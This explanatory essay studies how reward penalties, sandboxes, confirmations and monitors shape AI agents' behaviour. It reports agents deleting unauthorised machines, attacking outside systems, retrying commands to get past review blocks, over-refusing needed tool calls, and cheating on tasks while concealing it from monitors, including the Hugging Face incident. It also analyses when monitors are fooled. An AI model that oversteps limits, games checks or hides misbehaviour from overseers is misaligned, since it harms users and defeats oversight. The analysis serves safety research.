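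Sol took more grade-3 actions than GPT-5.5, though both took few. In one case during internal use at OpenAI, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them under those names where it looked, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Instructions that stressed persistence could make it worse.

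OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives figures for Sol and its successor. Besides the simulated coding tasks, it includes workplace tests with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 or higher, in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
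| Destructive actions in workplace tests, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions in workplace tests, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any bad outcome in workplace tests, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any bad outcome in workplace tests, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

At Astra's rate, a company that gave its agents 10,000 such coding tasks a day would see about six grade-3 actions a day. The rate for GPT-6 Sol, released later in September, falls between those of the other two models. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, it was 0.083%, compared with 0.131% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

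Penalties account for an unknown part of this improvement, because OpenAI also changed other parts of Astra's training. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose in training tasks, but it also taught the model with worked examples of its behavioural guidelines and changed the mix of text used in pretraining.

Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the tests. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra still had about 57% fewer grade-3 flags when those tasks were left out.

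In a less reassuring result from the same card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to get malicious code into someone else's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra seems to follow stated limits far more reliably than limits it has to infer.

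Anthropic has looked inside a model for the causes of destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, links internal activity patterns for calm and relaxation to less deliberation and more destructive behaviour, while patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. This suggests training models to think before running risky commands, as well as penalising the commands. But more thinking isn't always safer. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped partly because it was more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest levels of reasoning effort.

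### One deletion among four failures

The system cards give few details of how OpenAI computes its rewards. *RLVP*, from July 2026, describes a complete method for agents that make phone calls or handle support tickets. These agents must obey rules that don't help them succeed, such as not calling people outside business hours. Rewarding only the outcome can't teach these rules, and often encourages breaking them.

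Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for fixing a bug and 0 otherwise. Four rollouts all fail, and one of them also runs a destructive command. All four rewards are 0, so all four advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the destructive command. If the command carries a penalty of 1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, with an average of −0.25. The three harmless failures then have an advantage of +0.25 each and the destructive one has −0.75, so the model can learn from the group even though no rollout solved the task.

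When some rollouts succeed, the size of the penalty matters. Suppose one rollout fixes the bug cleanly, another fixes it but runs the destructive command, and two fail harmlessly. With a penalty of 0.5, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.375. The destructive success has an advantage of +0.125, so training makes its actions, including the destructive command, more probable. The advantage turns negative only when the penalty exceeds 2/3. In general, the penalty has to exceed

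1 − m

where m is the success rate of the other rollouts in the group. This is another form of the penalty threshold, and it is highest on tasks that the model rarely solves.

*RLVP* makes it harder for success to outweigh the penalty. A program checks every action against fixed rules, and the penalty applies only to the text of the command that breaks a rule. Training also scales the penalties and the outcome rewards separately before combining them. The calculations above simplify this by giving each rollout a single score.

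These penalties apply to actions, so like any list of forbidden actions, they can miss a way of causing harm that nobody wrote a rule for, as in the PocketOS deletion. The argument for penalising actions is that a program can easily and reliably detect many bad ones, whereas judging whether an agent is making progress is about as hard as the task itself.

The list of rules can be short. On a set of file-handling tasks, three general rules worked almost as well as rules written by hand. The general rules used only error codes and a label for each tool showing whether it observes, changes, verifies or ends something.

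### Fewer violations by a model that seldom succeeds

The most realistic test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types commands into a real command line. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |
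| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

Violations fell to less than a fifth. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop didn't come from doing less. Some of the increase in productive actions may come from the method itself, which rewards certain compliant actions as well as penalising bad ones.

The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between runs, but both figures are so low that the test can't show whether the penalties would hold back a model that usually succeeds. Simpler tasks in system administration and customer service provide better evidence. Models trained with the outcome reward alone solved these tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. For models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the full method brought violations close to zero and kept success high.

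### When the penalty is the only signal

*RLVP* also trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In one version, the model lost reward for every step that produced an error and gained nothing for a finished proof. Success fell to about zero in all three training runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing, and the delivery robot did not do its job for a similar reason.

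When the model also received credit for progress, it learned to prove every theorem in one run but still collapsed in the other two. *RLVP* draws four rules for designers from these and other experiments.

| Rule | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress | The agent avoids unproductive steps by taking no steps |
| Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act | The agent learns to do nothing |
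| Pair each penalty with credit for the compliant action | The agent learns the rule slowly and unreliably |
| Make sure the compliant action occurs in training and is hard to fake | The credit never applies, or the agent games the check |

One experiment shows why the compliant action has to occur in training. Before writing to a protected file, an agent had to read an access file and request permission. If it skipped this, the system reported that the write had succeeded but wrote nothing. The agent never read the access file on its own, even though its instructions included the rule, so there was no compliant action to reward. Every method based on rewards alone ended with a 0% success rate. A single demonstration raised it to 100%.

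Checkable rules can still be badly chosen. In simulated airline customer service, a general rule about confirming before making a tool call led the agent to stop making risky calls altogether, even when customers needed them. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided this problem but did no better on average than the outcome reward alone, because the hard part for the agent was working out which permitted change the customer wanted.

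*RLVP* also advises against letting a model judge its own compliance. In a test with a very small model, the self-judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its accusations were false. The model trained on these penalties committed 0.94 violations per episode and solved no tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 when a fixed rule set the penalties. The gap in success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported spread over the three runs, 0.47, is what one completely successful run and two with no successes would produce. Baldo and colleagues got useful results from penalties assigned by a language model, but their judge was a separate model and the penalties were added to a reward for good answers.

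### Favours at someone else's expense

An agent may harm people it has no contact with. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies agents that do each other favours in a shared code repository. One agent needs a change to a file that another agent owns. It is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. The owner can make the change directly, although its own task doesn't require the change and it gains nothing by helping.

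In the main experiment, with models from four companies, such favours occurred in 59% of the runs. On tasks where the obvious change would break an absent team's software, 44% of favours broke it. A safe alternative was always available. For example, an agent that needs larger pages of data can ask for its own setting instead of a higher limit for everyone. At most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours on these tasks did harm, compared with 25% to 75% for the other three models.

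Choudhury and colleagues then tried a penalty on GPT-6 Luna. Each agent normally earns 10 points for every test its own work passes. Under the penalty, all the agents lose 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team. The researchers put the scoring rule in the model's instructions and gave it a record of the points lost so far, but did not retrain it. The experiment therefore tests how a trained model responds to a stated penalty, not what it would learn from training with one.

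They also tried giving feedback without deducting points. The plain version listed the tests that had failed in the previous task, the shared files involved and who had changed them. A more detailed version also identified the exact edit that caused the failures. Each condition covered 200 tasks in which the obvious change was harmful.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a harmless favour |
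|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty nor feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 43.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 53.5% |
| Plain feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 61.5% |
| Detailed feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 69% |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made help safer partly by reducing help. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, are more favourable to the penalty. It halved the number of tasks with a harmful favour, and harmless favours became more common. But in some cases an agent held back from a change that would have hurt nobody. For example, one owner added a safe setting without the penalty, but with it only endorsed the same proposal and left the change to the reviewer, who never answered.

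Detailed feedback prevented harm about as well as the penalty did, and it allowed many more harmless favours. The feedback specified what to change, while a lost point indicated only that something had gone wrong. However, the penalty record also included the number of failed tests, and the feedback came with an instruction to take it into account, so the comparison isn't purely between a penalty and information.

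Two simpler measures each stopped the favours completely. Instructing agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed left the agents that needed help unable to finish their work. Keeping the reviewer available raised those agents' success rate from 54% to 93%. When agents cause harm by working around a broken procedure, repairing the procedure reduces the harm more than a penalty can.

### What a sandbox can stop

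Training makes a destructive command less probable, but a sandbox can make it impossible, whatever the model has learned. By default, OpenAI's coding agents can't edit files outside the project folder or use the network. The designer doesn't have to predict why an agent might delete a home directory, because the sandbox blocks the deletion whatever the reason. A ban on network access would also block deletions through a cloud provider's interface.

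But an agent has to be able to change the project's own files, and a sandbox that allows this also allows it to overwrite the user's edits to them. The same write command may carry out the user's request or destroy the user's work. OpenAI's training with simulated edits addresses this problem.

Many tasks also need more access than the default, for example to install a missing software package. When a command has to run outside the sandbox, OpenAI's Auto-review feature can have a second model check it first and block it if it looks unsafe. In a test that began just after such a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of rollouts at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3%, it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra couldn't have been trained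 on it.

Astra was less obedient when the obstacle came from its surroundings, such as an "access denied" message. It looked for a workaround in 19% of rollouts, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations had low stakes, but they show that training can leave a fair amount of unwanted persistence for a sandbox to contain.

### What a confirmation can stop

Asking for confirmation lets someone who knows whether the files matter make the decision. Because the confirmation policy is part of the model's instructions, OpenAI can change it as soon as a problem appears, without retraining the model. In OpenAI's tests of whether models ask for confirmation when they should, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions.

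In the workplace tests, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%, presumably because training had already removed most of the cases in which a reminder would help. Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

The policy works only if the model recognises which actions it has to ask about. According to OpenAI, in the July deletions the model had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary one. A rule to ask before deleting important files might not have helped, because the model had not identified the files as important. The sandbox would have stopped the command, because its restrictions don't depend on the model identifying the target correctly.

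Techzine recommends that users who grant an agent broad permissions keep a robust backup, so that a loss can be reversed. Users sometimes turn off the other protections. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing about 240 gigabytes of files to a Codex agent. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the account. The user had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create any files without running Python scripts. With the sandbox off, the user was relying on the model's training to protect everything on the drive.

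## When does a penalty lead an agent to hide harm instead of avoiding it?

A reward function can penalise only harm that something detects. Suppose the robot with the box loses 2 when a camera sees pieces of the vase on the floor, but it can push the pieces under a rug before the next picture. Hiding them takes one extra step, so the box arrives after five steps and the return is 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.90. The detour around the vase is still worth 5.31, and leaving the pieces in view is worth less than that. The penalty therefore leads the robot to hide the pieces instead of avoiding the vase. Raising the penalty to 200 makes no difference, because a robot that hides the pieces never incurs it.

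The penalty thresholds for spills assumed that every spill counts towards the penalty, so they no longer hold when the agent can influence which spills the designer finds out about.

### Gaming a measure and tampering with it

Visible breakage is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the vase's owner cares about. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* distinguishes two ways an agent can do well on a proxy without doing what the designer wanted. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a badly specified reward function, like the boat in a racing game that circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. In reward tampering, the agent changes the reward function itself. The robot with the rug is gaming its penalty, but it would be tampering if it edited the number the program subtracts for a broken vase.

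Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a gridworld in which an agent earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area. Words on the floor define which objects earn reward, and the agent can push these words. There are more rocks than diamonds, so an ordinary learning agent soon finds that it can push a word to make rocks earn reward and then collect rocks. Everitt and colleagues built another agent that judges each plan by the reward function in force when it makes the plan. That function gives no reward for rocks, so the agent has no reason to push the word, and in their experiments it kept collecting diamonds.

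This design doesn't protect the vase, because the current reward function penalises the agent only for broken pieces the camera sees. Hiding the pieces therefore earns the agent the most reward.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of a wider problem and consider the boundary imprecise. In principle, a reward function could penalise every form of tampering if the state included its effects. But the designer would need a way to detect those effects, and the agent might hide them too.

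### When can nobody game a proxy?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if an increase in its expected return can never go with a decrease in the true expected return. Let J₁ be the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Training that moves the agent from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes things worse.

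The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans three rooms, and the same arithmetic applies to vases. Suppose each room contains an equally valuable vase, and a policy is a choice of which vases to break. With cameras in two rooms, the proxy is unhackable, because a policy with fewer visible breakages can add at most one hidden breakage, so the total never rises. With a camera in only one room, the proxy is hackable, because breaking the two hidden vases scores better than breaking the visible one.

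Even two cameras are not enough if the robot can act at random. One policy breaks a visible vase half the time, and another always breaks the hidden vase. The second causes twice as much damage on average, but it gets the better score because the cameras never see that damage.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

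The proof is short for agents that can choose a policy at random at the start and stick to it. For the proxy to be unhackable, some policy must be best under both reward functions and another must be worst under both. An agent can mix the two, and a 40% mixture follows the best policy with 40% probability and the worst one otherwise. If a third policy's proxy return equals that of the 40% mixture but its true return equals that of the 60% mixture, then the 50% mixture has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the third policy, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both reward functions rank all policies identically.

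If only a finite list of policies is considered, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but training a neural network doesn't confine it to a short list. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help.

If a camera misses half of all breakages purely at random, the designer can double the penalty so that the robot's average penalty per breakage is the same as with a perfect camera. The ranking of policies is then unchanged. Missed detections become a problem when the chance of detection depends on what the agent does. Even then, Skalse and colleagues prove only that a damaging change of policy exists, and they acknowledge that their definition is conservative. To predict whether training will lead an agent to that change, a designer has to compare the reward from each option.

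### Four responses to an impossible task

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, makes this comparison for an agent that can cheat on its tasks. Completing a task earns 1. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that a monitor detects less often, or report that the task has no solution. Any cheating has a cost k, such as the effort of finding a loophole, and concealing it costs a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K. The penalty is the loss of the reward when the monitor detects cheating, so open and concealed cheating pay

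u_O = 1 − d_O − k

u_K = 1 − d_K − k − c

Suppose a programming task has contradictory requirements, so the agent's only honest option is to give up, for a payoff of 0. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and k and c are both 0.05.

| Response to the unsolvable task | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
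| Cheat and conceal it | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |
| Report the problem | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes concealment the agent's best choice, because hiding the harm reduces its reward by 0.05 but lowers its expected loss from detection by 0.60. Without the penalty, the agent gains nothing by hiding the harm.

The agent doesn't have to plan to hide harm. Suppose training compares four rollouts. Two give up, two cheat, and the monitor happens to miss one of the cheats. The missed cheat earns 1 and the other three rollouts earn 0, so its advantage is +0.75 and theirs is −0.25. Training then makes the less visible form of cheating more likely and giving up less likely. Hochberg compares this to the immune system, which destroys the tumour cells it recognises and so can favour the ones it doesn't.

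Concealed cheating may be rare at first and take a long time to spread, but as it replaces open cheating, the monitor flags fewer tasks. If 30% of tasks are unsolvable and the agent cheats on all of them, the monitor flags 27% of tasks when the cheating is open and 9% when it is concealed. The developer sees flags fall by two thirds, although the agent cheats as often as before.

The penalty works as intended on tasks the agent knows it can solve. If honest work reduces the reward by 0.05, the agent receives 0.95, well above the 0.60 from concealed cheating. But an agent is often unsure whether it can solve a task. If it thinks the task has probability w of being unsolvable, its expected reward for honest work is (1 − w) × 0.95, which falls below 0.60 once w exceeds about 0.37. The same penalty can therefore restore honest work on easy tasks but lead the agent to hide its cheating on hard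 ones.

### A better monitor or a larger fine

To make concealed cheating pay less than giving up, the developer needs

1 − d_K − 0.05 − 0.05 < 0

so the monitor has to detect more than 90% of the cheating that the agent conceals. Open cheating is cheaper, so the monitor has to detect more than 95% of that.

The developer can instead impose a fine on top of the lost reward. With a fine of φ, concealed cheating has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.3φ, which is negative once φ exceeds 2, twice the reward for the task. This assumes that the monitor never flags honest work. If it wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, giving up is sometimes fined too, and the fine has to exceed 0.60 / (0.3 − 0.1), or 3. If it flags honest work as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough.

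A fine that is too small can strengthen the incentive to hide. At φ = 1, open cheating yields −0.85, while concealed cheating yields 0.30, which is still better than giving up. The advantage of concealment has grown from 0.55 to 1.15.

The developer also has to choose the fine without knowing d_K. If a monitor flags 9% of tasks, the agent may be cheating on 30% of tasks and getting caught 30% of the time, or cheating on 10% and getting caught 90% of the time. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor with a second one that the developer never uses in training or in choosing between versions of the model. If the agent cheats on 30% of tasks and the second monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating, it flags 18% of tasks, and the developer can infer from the gap that the first monitor is missing cheating. The comparison fails if whatever hides the cheating from the first monitor also hides it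 from the second. It can also raise a false alarm if the monitors differ in how often they flag honest work.

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, by Gans and Holden (2026), approaches the same problem through the economics of law enforcement. Inspections can normally be rare if the punishment is severe enough, but fines are limited by what people can pay. A developer who writes an agent's training objective can make the penalty as large as necessary. Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent, if evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't find out in advance whether it will be audited.

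No fine deters an agent that can erase the evidence of a violation and still gain overall. In the example above, if d_K were zero, concealed cheating would be worth 0.90 however large the fine. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing deters some agents but leads those that still break the rules to hide it better. As auditing increases, the auditor can therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining violators.

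### Agents that expected a check

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

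Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They had read the public description of the evaluation and expected a further check on how they had found the answers, so they kept attacking other systems in the hope of passing it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Gans and Holden point out that the worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which could lose them no more than the credit for the task. If an agent expects only this sanction and loses nothing by making an attempt, it never does worse by cheating than by stopping.

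Some agents also tried to disguise what they had done. Hochberg cautions that this doesn't show that training against a monitor taught them to hide their actions. An agent may hide things simply because it expects somebody to look. OpenAI's alignment blog uses the term reward-seeking for a model that acts on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model could start hiding harm before it was ever penalised for it.

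### Removing the reward for cheating

If cheating adds no reward, whether or not anyone detects it, the agent's total on the unsolvable task is −0.05 for open cheating and −0.10 for concealed cheating. Giving up scores higher than both, and concealment only lowers the total. For a coding agent, the developer might remove the reward for cheating by making the test files read-only and scoring the code on tests that the agent never sees.

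*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) attributes reward hacking to the objective, because training reinforces solutions that developers dislike without indicating to the model that they dislike them. The essay supports changing the objective, which addresses this problem directly, whereas a penalty on detected cases leaves undetected cases rewarded.

But the developer has to find the flaw that lets cheating earn reward, which still means tracing causes. Hochberg adds that developers tend to repair the flaws their monitors reveal. Cheating that exploits flaws the monitors miss still earns reward, so a series of repairs can also favour hidden cheating, unless the developer audits the training tasks independently.

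With side effects, there may be no flaw to repair. The robot is rewarded for delivering the box, which its owner wants, and the broken vase is a by-product. Withholding the reward whenever a vase breaks would require detecting the breakage, which again depends on the camera. The owner could move the vase, much as a protective sheet keeps a rug clean, but only after noticing that the vase was at risk.

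### Paying for an honest report of failure

A developer who has to keep the penalty can also reward the agent for reporting that a task has no solution. In the example, this reward has to exceed 0.60, the payoff from concealed cheating. If it is 0.70, an agent that knows a task is unsolvable does best by reporting it.

The agent could also collect the reward for reporting by reporting tasks that it can solve. If the effort of honest work subtracts 0.05 from its reward, the agent nets 0.95, so a false report isn't worthwhile on a task it is sure it can solve. If the effort subtracts 0.35, the agent nets only 0.65, and the false report is better. To deter false reports, the developer then has to check more than one report in fourteen and give no reward for the false ones.

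Checking is harder to get right when the agent is unsure whether a task can be solved. In the earlier case where honest work costs 0.05, an agent that faces no checks reports any task that it thinks has more than a 26% chance of being unsolvable, so it abandons some tasks that it would probably have solved. If the developer checks every report, an honest but mistaken report earns nothing, while concealed cheating still earns 0.60. The agent then cheats and conceals it whenever it puts the chance that the task is unsolvable between 37% and 86%. Checking about 23% of reports avoids both problems as far as possible, because the agent then works honestly below 37% and reports above it. But the developer can't calculate that rate without knowing how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

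Whether the reward for reports starts before the penalty or with it may also matter. Hochberg simulated a small neural network that used the same weights for solvable and unsolvable tasks. When the reward and the penalty started together, the network was still concealing its cheating at the end of 50 of 100 runs. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports. This may be because a network that has already learned to conceal rarely tries reporting, so it has few chances to learn that reporting earns more reward.

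After the July incident, OpenAI began expanding graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In settings where an agent can erase evidence, Gans and Holden also recommend giving it credit for stopping, because this reduces what it gains by continuing. For the robot, this could mean a reward for reporting that the only route to the door would break the vase.

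### What happened in training against monitors

The best-known evidence of concealment comes from an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), which Hochberg summarises. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second model reading its reasoning flagged cheating. After limited training, the penalised model was more capable and better aligned. With prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning. This matches the prediction that a penalty can appear to work for some time before concealment spreads.

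Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the monitor's accuracy. Cundy and Gleave (2025) penalised language models for answers that a lie detector flagged. Models trained with a less accurate detector learned to evade it and deceived in more than 85% of their answers, while those trained with a more accurate one answered honestly. In an Anthropic experiment, a penalty on cheating in coding tasks stopped the cheating and prevented it from spreading into wider misbehaviour. The cheating was easy to detect, so the monitor probably missed little of it.

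These results match the payoff model's predictions only in direction. None of the researchers measured the probability of detection or how much reward an agent gives up to conceal harm, so nobody has tested the thresholds on a real language model.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) released with *The Obfuscation Atlas*. In each run, a language model earned reward for code that passed one visible test, while further tests stayed hidden. A probe (a small classifier) scored the model's internal activity for signs of deception, and the model lost reward in proportion to that score. Hochberg compared the share of answers that passed the visible test with the share that passed all the tests. A large gap means that much of the code passed the visible test without solving the problem, though ordinary errors can also contribute.

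| Size of the penalty | Runs | Runs with a gap above 30 percentage points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 46 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 31 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 13 | 14% |

The 29 runs with no penalty are a comparison group outside the 266. Large gaps became much rarer as the penalty increased, which is evidence against the idea that heavier penalties generally lead models to hide misbehaviour. The hidden tests measured the behaviour directly, so a model couldn't close the gap just by lowering the probe's score. A model could have closed the gap by failing the visible test too, but this rarely explained the smaller gaps. Hochberg compared pairs of runs that differed only in penalty size. In 58 pairs the gap was at least five points smaller at the higher penalty, and in 56 of those the model also passed all the tests more often.

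But a low probe score was a poor guide to any individual run. Of the 119 runs with an average score of 0.1 or less, 75 still had a gap of more than ten points. Hochberg then applied the same probe to the original model, before this training, as it processed the same answers. Only 67 runs scored low both times, and 33 of those still had a gap of more than ten points. In all 33, training had only weakly limited how far the model could drift from its original behaviour. None of the runs with stronger limits that scored low both times had such a gap.

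The penalties in these runs were present from the start, whereas the payoff model describes a penalty that a developer adds after discovering cheating, so the runs can't show how often such a penalty would lead an agent to hide its cheating. They suggest that a developer should judge a penalty by hidden tests of the behaviour itself, where such tests exist, rather than by the score that the penalty depends on.

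### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. According to Hochberg, when the system flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. OpenAI's stated reason is that penalising flagged samples could select for concealed cheating.

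If a flagged sample earned its reward by cheating, leaving the reward unchanged makes the model more likely to cheat that way again. OpenAI accepts this to avoid training the model to evade the monitor. If the monitor still detects cheating, the developer at least has a chance to find and fix the task that rewarded it.

OpenAI still uses penalties, for example in training against destructive actions. The graders that score a task can still factor in how the model completed it. Hochberg notes that lowering the reward for detected misbehaviour creates the same incentive to conceal it as any other penalty. Keeping the monitors separate gives OpenAI a source of evidence that hasn't been directly optimised against in training, but it doesn't remove that incentive.

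Such a separation can fail by accident. While training some models, OpenAI unintentionally graded their chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write before answering, and later investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern this had added about deploying the models. The review still gave a tentative 3% chance that the training had led the models to leave power-seeking goals or other worrying thoughts out of their written reasoning.
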